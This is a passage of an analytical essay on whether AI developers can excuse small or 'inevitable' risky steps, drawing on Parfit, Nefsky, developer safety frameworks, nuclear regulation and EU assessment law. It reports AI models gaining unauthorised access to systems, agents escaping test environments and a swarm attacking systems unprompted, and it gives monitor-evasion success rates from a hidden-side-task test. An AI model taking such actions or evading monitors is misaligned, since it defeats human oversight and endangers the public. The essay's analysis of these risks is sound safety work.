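Even if a rival is certain to take the step, it will probably do so later. Budolfson thinks nobody has to give up their last days to delay the asteroid in his example by a thousandth of a second. If eight billion people each live a thousandth of a second longer, they gain about 93 days between them, which Parfit would count as equal to 93 more days for one person. So Budolfson's verdict seems to rest partly on a different excuse, that an effect too small to notice doesn't count.

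Budolfson's example also leaves out any chance of rescue. Suppose engineers were building something to deflect the asteroid. Each delay would then give them a little more time to finish, and might save everyone.

Safety research could play that part for AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that it is lowering the chance that a particular step would kill everyone by a quarter of a percentage point a month. Putting off the step by a month then prevents

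0.0025 × 8,000,000,000 = 20,000,000 expected deaths.

At that rate, even one second is worth about eight lives.

A developer's lead determines how long it can delay the first such step. If it is three months ahead of everyone else, it can delay the step by up to three months. If it is in second place, its restraint may not delay the step at all. The excuse that the harm would have happened anyway is therefore weakest for the leading developer.

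Extra time is also more useful at some stages than at others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, and compares studying the safety of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers far more, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he also points out that delay can do harm, and gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

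In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) reports a company's statement that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. That may be so, but if the new front-runner needs three months to catch up, the pause also gives researchers those three months.

### What safety frameworks say about rivals

In AI policy, this argument usually appears as a claim about marginal risk, the risk an act adds to existing risk, including risk from what others do. Several developers have written it into their safety frameworks.

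The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if it confirmed that another developer had released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These terms may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

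The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all the relevant developers apply them, and that DeepMind's own adoption of them might depend on what the others did.

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company now says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. The reason, according to the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective since July, is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

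The policy doesn't give Anthropic automatic permission to match a rival's release. If the company judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and defends going ahead partly on the grounds that it would add little to that risk, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds little to the total.

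In its policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither covers a situation that Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for, in which several companies are close together and some are careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

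These clauses make the most sense when a rival's system can actually replace the developer's own. Suppose anyone can already download a model that gives effective help with a certain kind of cyberattack. If another developer blocks that help in its own model, attackers will use the first one. The block then prevents little harm, and it may hinder people who defend computer networks.

### When rivals add to the danger

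Rivals often add to a danger without replacing anyone's share of it. Suppose that a laboratory has such poor security that it runs a 1 per cent risk of starting a pandemic each month. If its staff discover that another laboratory is just as careless, they have learned nothing that excuses them. With independent leaks, the chance that at least one laboratory starts a pandemic in a given month is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent.

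The first laboratory still adds 0.99 points, almost exactly what it would add if the other didn't exist.

George's case is different because only one chemist can have the job. When a developer says that a rival will release a dangerous agent "anyway", it may mean only that the rival will release one too, so there will be two dangerous agents. If every long unattended run carries its own small risk, the rival's runs do not make the developer's runs any safer. The marginal argument is therefore usually weaker for loss of control than for misuse.

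The argument that the harm would have happened anyway can excuse everyone at once, even where one system would be enough to do the harm. If two companies release equally dangerous systems on the same day, each can point out that the danger would exist without its system. The companies are like the two gunmen in Parfit's example, who both shoot him when either bullet alone would have killed him.

A developer can also pass a marginal test by taking smaller steps. Suppose no release may add more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk from existing systems, and two companies take turns, each adding 0.1 points to the level the other has just reached. After a hundred releases they would have added 10 points without breaking the rule. The problem gets worse with more companies. If ten companies each raised the total risk by 1 per cent every month, it would grow by about 10 per cent a month and more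 than triple in a year.

OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's would slow such a race, but a company slightly safer than a reckless one may still be very dangerous. Anthropic's promise to report absolute risk is more useful because it would let readers see total risk growing.

### Three developers

Only a few companies build the most capable systems, but any one of them may not add a large share of the risk. With three equal developers, the amount each adds can be far from a third.

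Suppose that each of three developers has an independent 80 per cent chance of building a system capable of killing everyone. Whoever gets there first has a 10 per cent chance of having aligned its system, meaning that the system wants what people want it to want. An aligned system prevents any later disaster, and a misaligned one kills everybody. The chance that at least one developer succeeds in building such a system is

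1 − 0.2³ = 99.2 per cent,

and the chance of doom is nine-tenths of that, or 89.28 per cent. With two developers, the figures are 96 per cent and 86.4 per cent.

| Developers | Chance that somebody builds it | Chance of doom | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

So the third developer adds only 2.88 points, less than a thirtieth of the total. But the same is true of each developer, as long as the other two continue. Their separate contributions sum to 8.64 points, although together they add more than 89 points of risk. Even 2.88 points of added risk means about 230 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

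The gap is so small mainly because the other two developers are almost certain to build the system without the third. If each developer had only a 1 per cent chance of building it, the third would raise the chance of doom from about 1.79 to 2.67 per cent, adding nearly a third of the total. Each developer adds about a third of the risk when the risks from all three are low and independent.

The example also assumes that the first system alone determines whether everyone survives. Suppose instead that an aligned system offers no protection against later ones, and that each system has its own 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance of survival is then 7.84 per cent with two developers and about 2.2 per cent with three, so the third developer cuts the chance of survival by nearly three-quarters.

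The calculation also assumes that the third developer does not affect how careful the others are. If companies were more careful in a race between two than in a race between three, so that the first system had a 20 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance of doom with two developers would be 76.8 per cent, and the third would add more than 12 percentage points by joining.

The third developer could also be safer than the rest, which is what Anthropic hopes to be. If the other two each have a 10 per cent chance of aligning their systems, the third needs about a 19 per cent chance to avoid making things worse. With a 50 per cent chance, it would lower the risk of doom by about 10 percentage points. So a developer can defend joining a dangerous race only if it can show that it is considerably safer than its rivals, because joining also makes it more likely that somebody builds the system.

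Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a careful company can make its rivals more careful. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become more interested in it. He thinks this works best if Anthropic leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

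The example leaves out the possibility that the developers could agree to stop. If all three stopped, the risk would fall from 89.28 per cent to zero. A developer who believed these figures would have little reason to want to win, since even with no rivals it would be 72 per cent likely to kill everyone, including its own staff. It would instead need confidence that the others were stopping too.

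### A duty to seek agreement

Suppose a developer can't reduce the risk by holding back alone. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, argues that people in this position have a duty to organise, by taking steps towards an institution that can prevent the harm reliably and fairly, and by adjusting what they do to how others respond. Kahn's reason is that morality would be deficient if it left people exposed to serious harm that others could foresee and avoid. The duty exists only if the harm is serious and people can prevent it together.

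Kahn prefers an authority to individual restraint because more people obey a government than follow an informal norm, and because an authority can share the burden fairly. An authority can also choose one rule when any of several would work if everyone followed it.

But if the harm is close and agreement is likely to come too late, Kahn thinks people also have a duty to hold back in the meantime, unless they have a strong reason to act. Kahn bases this duty on Nefsky's account of helping. The duty lapses if the harm becomes inevitable. So a developer can't fulfill its whole duty by lobbying for regulation while taking every step the regulation would forbid.

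Kahn also considers Parfit's 1984 principle, which suggests asking only the smallest group that could prevent the harm to hold back. In one example, twenty people release one chemical into a lake, thirty release a second and forty release a third. Each chemical is harmless alone, but together they produce a gas that kills six people. On Parfit's principle, only the twenty have to stop. Kahn objects that any one of them could then make the effort fail by refusing, and that it is unfair to burden only these twenty when they did nothing worse than the other seventy. Likewise, if one company supplies a capable model, another gives it tools and a third removes the human checks, all three have a reason to hold back.

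Kahn writes about very large numbers of people who don't coordinate. A handful of AI developers can negotiate much more easily, and each has far more influence over the result. If one leading company refuses to join an agreement, the others may well abandon it. So even if a developer couldn't stop its rivals by pausing alone, it might still be able to wreck an agreement that would stop them all.

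Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on developing AI responsibly: the companies trust each other, they gain a lot if everyone cooperates, they lose a lot if nobody does, a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much, and one that cheats doesn't gain much. They point out that the first company into a market doesn't always come out ahead, because later ones can learn from it. If that is true of AI, developers lose less by holding back than they fear.

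### The calls of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for help with this problem in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported it on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that automated AI research could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI development. The letter doesn't commit any company to slowing down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, adds in a comment that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the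 government gets involved.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps, partly in response to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. The first is for each company to give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they can check whether it is keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this step alone. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, which Amodei says will partly need government support for legal reasons. The third is for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

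Amodei's November essay outlines legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

OpenAI has similarly proposed that developers show their safeguards are adequate before they pass each of a series of agreed capability thresholds (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground. It also says that it paused training and evaluation of its own most capable models to work on safety, which put it at some competitive disadvantage. This is evidence that a leading company can withstand at least a short pause.

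These proposals would improve some of the conditions that Askell and colleagues list. Outside evaluators would give companies a reason to trust each other, and shared thresholds would reduce the disadvantage of being careful. The proposals would do less about a country that refuses to join.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position could favour rules that preserve its lead. This is a good reason to let governments and independent evaluators set the rules, though it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the need for them.

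The calls also make it harder to claim that rivals will go ahead whatever one developer does. Karpf reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. If they meant it, what they do next depends partly on what Anthropic does, and vice versa. A developer that predicts its rivals' next step without first offering to hold back if they do overlooks that the offer could help change what they do.

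## One developer taking many steps

A developer can blame its rivals for the steps they would have taken anyway, but not for its own. Suppose a company with no rival close behind grants its agents a hundred small freedoms over three years, and together these lead to a catastrophe. The company might still say that no single freedom made a difference.

The torturer in Parfit's Bad Old Days, who turns one victim's switch a thousand times, can say that no single turn makes a difference. But his turns together do, because if he had stayed at home, his victim would have ended the day in mild pain instead of agony. He can therefore use the no-difference defence only if each turn counts as a separate act.

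### Counting the acts

Spiekermann thinks carbon emissions are a poor example of the puzzle. Nobody may be able to notice the effect of one short pleasure drive, but the drive is part of a year's driving, which does have noticeable effects. Drawing on the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, he argues that people who judge acts by their consequences can criticise the year's driving even if they struggle to criticise the single drive. He finds the torturer who presses his button only once much harder to deal with, because that press isn't part of any larger act of his own. A developer that takes a hundred steps is more like the driver, because its steps can be judged together.

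But acts can be counted in more than one way. When OpenAI gave Codex internet access, it could have counted that as one act, as several (one for each group of customers), or as part of the longer act of turning a coding tool into an independent worker. A company that wants an excuse will choose a smaller unit than its critics will.

If managers decide to extend unattended work from eight hours to a week and then release the change an hour at a time, the 160 releases carry out one decision, and it makes sense to judge that decision by where it leads. Often, though, there is no such plan, and different managers approve the steps over several years without expecting the series to go so far. The manager who approves step 60 can say that the first 59 have already been taken.

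A company can usually withdraw a freedom it has given an AI system, at least before a point of no return, whereas a driver cannot take back exhaust. At step 60, the company is therefore choosing whether to have sixty freedoms in force, fifty-nine, or none. It is responsible for the total because it is still choosing to keep the earlier ones.

In a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man wears a device that runs an electric current through his body. Once a week he may turn the current up by an amount too small to feel, and he receives $10,000 each time. He can never turn it down. Every increase seems worth the money, yet he ends up in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to zero.

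Spiekermann considers it clearly irrational to bring the worst outcome on yourself in this way, and thinks that someone who reflected on the whole series would stop wanting every increase. He doubts that the lesson applies to groups, where the harm is neither self-inflicted nor caused by one person. A developer that takes all the steps itself is more like Quinn's man than a group is, because its own staff would be among the victims of a catastrophe. Unlike him, it can also reduce the autonomy it has already given the AI.

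Quinn's man could protect himself by choosing a final setting before he starts. His choice would be somewhat arbitrary, since the next setting would feel the same. But if he rejects every stopping point for that reason, he will end up at the highest setting. A developer has the same reason to set a limit in advance, even if it can't show that the limit is exactly right.

### Whether some step must be at fault

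Anyone who condemns a whole series of steps for its expected harm must also judge the individual steps. Nefsky argued, in discussing Ms. Lavish and Ms. Green, that under the standard theory a habit of driving can't be wrong unless at least some of the drives are wrong.

Autonomy steps differ more than Sunday drives do, so the theory needn't condemn all of them. Suppose that each of the first 30 steps does 2 units more good than harm. The next 20 build on them, and each does 5 units more harm than good. The net effect is

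30 × 2 − 20 × 5 = −40.

The series as a whole is bad, but only the last 20 steps are at fault.

Fault is harder to assign when the danger comes from a combination. Suppose an agent with internet access is harmless, and so is an agent that can start copies of itself, but an agent that can do both carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. Whichever permission comes second adds the whole risk. The team that granted the second permission could fairly complain that the other team's permission was just as necessary.

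The first permission isn't innocent if the company is likely to grant the other one later. If the chance of that is 40 per cent, the first permission carries a risk of

0.4 × 1 per cent = 0.4 per cent,

assuming that the company would otherwise never grant it. Nothing would go wrong if the company stopped there, but it probably knows whether it is in the habit of stopping. An honest estimate of a step's risk has to include the later steps that are likely to follow.

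Nefsky mentions that we could avoid condemning single acts by applying expected harm only to patterns of action. Lavish often takes drives that each carry a minuscule risk, while Green rarely does, so Lavish's pattern could be wrong even though none of her drives is. Nefsky calls this a major departure from the usual theory. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman similarly claim that a pattern of activity can be irrational even though none of the momentary actions in it is. A student who fails a piano exam because she hardly practised, for instance, may not have made a mistake on any particular evening.

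### A duty not to contribute too much

Nefsky favours what she calls an imperfect obligation, which requires people to avoid contributing to the harm enough of the time, but not every time. In one of her examples, if a large shift to fair trade coffee would greatly reduce the exploitation of farmers, people ought generally to buy it. They can occasionally have a cup at a café that doesn't offer fair trade coffee, without needing a special excuse, but they shouldn't do so daily.

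Nefsky bases this duty on her account of helping. Because so little depends on any one occasion, she thinks the duty is to hold back often enough. On some versions of the duty, a particular drive is wrong because the driver has already emitted too much, while on others only the driver's overall pattern is wrong.

Nefsky also uses the idea against Sinnott-Armstrong, who found nothing wrong with one Sunday drive and concluded that individuals have no duty to cut their emissions. She replies that a duty to keep emissions low could require drastic cuts without forbidding that drive. Similarly, a company may be right that there is nothing wrong with the latest permission it gave its AI, but it doesn't follow that the company may keep granting similar ones.

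Säde Hormio also thinks the debate has paid too much attention to single occasions. In her paper in Campbell and Torpman's *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024), she separates the question of whether to do a type of thing from the question of whether to do it today. Someone can have a general reason not to waste water without that reason applying every time they turn on a tap. She says small contributions accumulate "horizontally" across many people and "vertically" within one person's life.

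Hormio is more interested in how a person's actions affect that person than in adding up their effects on the world, as other philosophers have done. People who contribute to a harm every day may become numb to it and stop living by their own values. In one of her examples, someone puts up posters about saving water but neglects to vote for water-saving taps. A company that publishes warnings about losing control of AI while it removes one human check after another would behave in much the same way.

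A company's integrity matters little compared with a catastrophe, and a sincere company could still cause one. Numbness to repeated steps is more worrying because it could increase the risk. Reviewers who have approved 99 steps without incident may look less carefully at the hundredth, which may need the most attention if it builds on all the others.

### How much autonomy would be too much

Nefsky leaves open how much is too much, and thinks the answer could differ between an ambulance driver and a teacher who can take the bus to school. For emissions, some philosophers propose that each person keep to a fair share of a global budget, which scientists can express in tonnes. AI autonomy has no such unit, so a company limited to ten steps a year could combine several steps into one.

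It would make more sense to limit the combined result of the steps. A company could cap how long its agents run unchecked and how long it takes to stop them all, and set a minimum share of their actions that a person must review. These limits would apply however many steps the company took to reach them. They would only approximate a limit on risk, since nobody knows exactly how much risk a given amount of unattended work creates.

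A yearly allowance would also be a mistake. Hormio describes an island where pumping water from any well lets gas into a "Box of Doom". The gas slowly escapes through small holes, but it starts to build up if the islanders pump too much in a year, and the box explodes if enough builds up over several years. A yearly limit works there because the gas escapes. But most permissions stay in force until someone withdraws them, so their risks would add up over the years even if the company never exceeded its allowance.

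A cumulative limit therefore has to cover every freedom in force, however old. Oddly, this means a company might have to refuse a step it would have accepted two years earlier. But it could make room for the step by withdrawing an old permission that people hardly use, or by supervising one better. The limit would force the company to decide which freedoms are worth their risk.

A limit that suits car drives may be too lenient for a harm that happens only once. A family that drives too much this year can drive less next year, and the extra emissions will have made climate change only slightly worse. A company that goes too far with AI autonomy may have no chance to make up for it later. Its limit on autonomy should therefore be well below the level at which it thinks the danger begins, especially since that estimate may be wrong.

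Some steps can also be taken only once. Nefsky notes that if people have a duty to do their fair share, the duty becomes strict when each of them has a single chance to act. In an election, for example, each person votes only once, so nobody can do their share by voting "often enough". A developer can remove the last human check on how its agents train their successors only once, so a rule against doing such things too often gives no guidance. The developer needs a separate rule for that step, such as a ban until outside experts have agreed on what evidence would show it is safe.

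Nefsky adds that some people would find it easier to give up meat entirely than to eat it in moderation. Similarly, staff at a company under pressure from customers and investors would probably find it easier to defend a flat ban on certain permissions than to argue each time about whether the company had already granted too many.

### Small changes to a nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators face a similar problem. The owner of a reactor may want to test its valves less often or keep a pump out of service for longer during repairs, and each change may add very little risk. Regulatory Guide 1.174 explains how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges such requests. One of the NRC's main measures is core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that a reactor's core will be severely damaged.

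| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, even without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The NRC has a second set of figures, ten times stricter, for accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can take shelter or leave. All these figures come from the January 2018 revision, which was still the latest in the NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, in February 2026.

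By itself, the first row of the table would let a plant become dangerous in small steps. Suppose that a plant starts with a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 and its owner makes 100 changes, each adding 9 in 10 million. The total becomes

0.00002 + 100 × 0.0000009 = 0.00011,

or slightly more than 1 in 10,000, although the NRC would class every one of the changes as very small.

To prevent this, the NRC expects owners to track the cumulative effect of their changes, including effects they can't quantify. With each new request, they should report any earlier changes their risk model doesn't yet include. If there are signs that the total is considerably above 1 in 10,000, they should concentrate on reducing it. An owner can also submit several changes together, so that improvements offset increases in risk. But the NRC doesn't want owners to make a likely kind of accident more probable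 in exchange for protection against an unlikely one.

This is less strict than a true cumulative limit, because owners follow the guide voluntarily and the NRC treats its figures as approximate. But an owner who follows it can't propose a new change without accounting for the earlier ones.

AI developers can't copy the NRC's figures because they have nothing like an engineer's model of a reactor. Even the NRC says that nobody can yet explicitly calculate how an organisation's management affects the risk of an accident. Even without such a model, developers could list every permission in force, note what each one changed and why they accepted it, and review the whole list before adding another.

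### Splitting a project into pieces

European environmental law has a rule against a related trick. Authorities must assess the environmental effects of certain projects before approving them, so developers have a reason to divide a large project into pieces that are each too small to need an assessment. The European Commission's *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), a collection of court rulings, traces the rule to a case that the Commission brought against Ireland.

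Ireland required no assessment for peat extraction on less than 50 hectares, however valuable the site. According to the Commission's complaint, set out in the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999), a company began extracting peat in 1994 from a bog in County Tipperary that the authorities had recognised as scientifically important. The area was below the threshold, so nobody assessed it. By the time the question came up in 1996, the extraction covered more than 50 hectares. In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, the Commission pointed to 59 new sites where people had cleared land for farming. Together they covered 256 hectares, but they averaged little more than 4 hectares each, far below the 100-hectare threshold for such projects.

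Ireland replied that the Commission hadn't proved any actual abuse. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental law, the Court nevertheless ruled that a country can't ignore cumulative effects if this would let all projects of a certain type escape assessment even though together they are likely to have significant effects. In a later case, the Court required an assessment of a long power line that crossed a border, although the section in one country was too short to need one on its own. By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't escape scrutiny by spreading its permissions across several products.

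The Court also says that when authorities approve a project in stages, they must normally assess its effects before the main decision, as long as they can identify them by then. In 2019 the Court applied this rule to a Belgian law that extended the life of two nuclear power stations by ten years. It held that parliament should in principle have had the effects assessed before passing the law, even though the operators still needed further permits. A developer that decides to build agents that can work alone for a week should likewise assess the whole week at that point, instead of treating each extra hour as a minor change later.

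The European rule requires only an assessment, so the authorities may still approve a damaging project after studying it. A proposal from December 2025 could also weaken the rule for projects that grow over time. According to a summary from the European Parliament, changes and extensions would face only a preliminary check of whether they were likely to have significant effects. The remaining protection would then depend on whether officials also counted the earlier changes.

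### Whether AI has a cumulative limit

Two important AI laws count all the computing power used to train a model, so a developer can't stay below their thresholds by dividing the training into smaller runs. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later rounds of training as well as the first. But these totals only determine which models the rules cover, and neither law limits the combined risk of all the freedoms that a developer later gives its agents.

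No leading AI developer appears to have published such a limit either. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's safety policy was closer to the NRC's approach. It required a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of improvements to a model had accumulated, even if each was small. This rule set when the company should reassess the risk but not how much risk it should accept. Anthropic now promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, which also takes earlier steps into account, but this promise doesn't commit it to keeping the risk below a certain level.

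If a company set a cumulative limit for itself, it could later change it. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. A company could also raise its limit a little at a time, with the excuse that each increase was too small to matter. The limit would be more credible if an outside body had to approve any increase and compared every proposed limit with the original one.

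## When a developer can honestly call a step negligible

No leading developer has published a limit on its total risk, so outsiders judge each new release largely by what the company says about it. Anthropic rates the danger from its models in words rather than numbers, and it has repeatedly stopped short of calling that danger "negligible".

### Anthropic's ratings

The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. In February 2026 Anthropic called the same risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". That rating did not cover deliberate misuse by people. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic (2026) again rated the risk "very low", but higher than for earlier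 models. In August the company raised its rating to "low".

So the risk had already grown at least once without a change in the rating. The August change was a response to several incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases because an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

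Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the August rating with eight claims, including that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The evidence includes tests, experience with earlier models and monitoring of how staff use the current ones. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Models might hide their actions better or recognise tests more often than it believes, or their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger.

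When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it asked only whether anything about the new model weakened the August claims, rather than making the whole argument again. One result that might have weakened them came from LinuxArena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitoring system noticing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had since switched to a stronger model for monitoring. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15 per cent of the time against the old monitor. Against the new one, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when it could reason before acting and 22 per cent when it couldn't. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better than Mythos Preview at undermining its oversight, and kept the rating at "low".

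Counting the better monitor is fair, since the danger depends on the safeguards as well as the model. But 22 per cent is nearly one and a half times 15 per cent, and Anthropic had to improve its monitoring just to stay roughly level.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR was more critical of a separate claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic based this claim mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report didn't adequately support it.

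Anthropic's later statements on automated research are more cautious and rest on more evidence. In August it rated this risk "low" but said it was less confident than before, partly because its most concrete tests had become too easy for its models. It has also built a test from real faults that its engineers solved. It thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent on this test, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

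A reviewer with access only to a company's report can check whether its conclusions follow, but can't easily tell what the company left out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect better terms in future.

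### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Full safety cases were still a goal when OpenAI described them in September.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises the company's safeguards at each stage from research to public release. During research, models have no live internet access, and OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its models try to escape. Before employees can use a model, the company checks that it behaves as intended and that monitors can detect unsafe actions. The model can then use the internet and company systems. Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests and examines any alerts from employees' use,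 and outside parties test its most capable models.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Google DeepMind likewise defines critical capability levels and reports whether a new model has reached one. These levels stay fixed when a company releases a new model, but the public can't tell from "sufficiently minimized" how much risk is left.

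There is some evidence that OpenAI's reviews affect its decisions, since the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI doesn't claim that its isolated computing environments can't be breached. On the day OpenAI published the paper, California announced that it was suing the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from test environments.

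Passing the tests at one stage also doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well at the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work for long periods. When a limited number of employees used it, they found kinds of failure that the earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access and built new tests from what it learned. The company also observed that a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted, so developers have reason to treat longer unattended work as a change in the danger even when the model stays the same.

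Developers often give a model more autonomy after its release. Codex, for example, gained internet access eighteen days after its launch. A review at release covers a step like that only if the reviewers considered what the model might do with the extra freedom.

### Four meanings of "negligible"

When a company calls a step negligible, it may be making any of four claims. The first three can be true even if the company's systems are extremely dangerous.

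| What the company means | How it could be true of a dangerous system |
|---|---|
| Our tests found no change | The tests were too small, or measured the wrong thing |
| The change from our last model is small | The last model was already dangerous |
| We add little to the risk from our rivals | The rivals' systems are dangerous too |
| The risk itself is small | It couldn't be |

Companies can legitimately make all four kinds of statement. When Anthropic says its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-term strategic deception, it is reporting the result of a search. When it says the new model's behaviour implies no more risk than Mythos 5 posed, it is comparing the model with an earlier one. Under the marginal-risk clauses in safety frameworks, companies compare themselves with their competitors. Only the overall rating of "low" is about the danger itself, though readers can mistake the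 other statements for ratings of it.

Even a statement about the danger itself needs a number. Most people would call a 1 in 10,000 chance of something low, but the same chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Anthropic's rating can't be converted directly into expected deaths, because it covers actions that would make a later catastrophe substantially more likely without making it certain. But a company could show readers what it means by "low" by giving a range of probabilities, even a rough one.

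### Comparing each model with the last

Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks into a single capability index. On this index, Mythos 5 scores 159.5, Claude Opus 5 scores 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 scores 162.0. The 95 per cent confidence intervals around these scores are nine to eleven points wide and overlap heavily, so the scores alone are weak evidence that any of these models is more capable than the one before. But Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, scores 130, and the 32-point gap between it and Mythos 5.1 is too large to be noise.

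The index measures what models can do, which isn't the same as how dangerous they are, and Anthropic shows the whole series on one chart. A company that reported only the comparison with its last model could lose sight of the total. Suppose that each new model is 20 per cent riskier than the one before, and that the company's tests can detect only an increase of 50 per cent or more. After ten releases the risk has multiplied by

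1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2.

All ten reports could truthfully state that the tests had found no change.

The remedy is to also compare every new model with the same early one, much as Kagan's victim compares two similar pains with a third state. This is difficult because tests become too easy. Anthropic didn't run its older automated research tasks on Mythos 5.1, since recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. Once models reach the maximum score on a test, it can't show any difference between later models. A company then needs a harder test, and it has to give that test to some of its older models too if it wants to measure how much its models have improved.

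### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose that a company tests an agent n times and sees no failures. If each run has an independent chance r of failing, the chance of a clean record is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 per cent:

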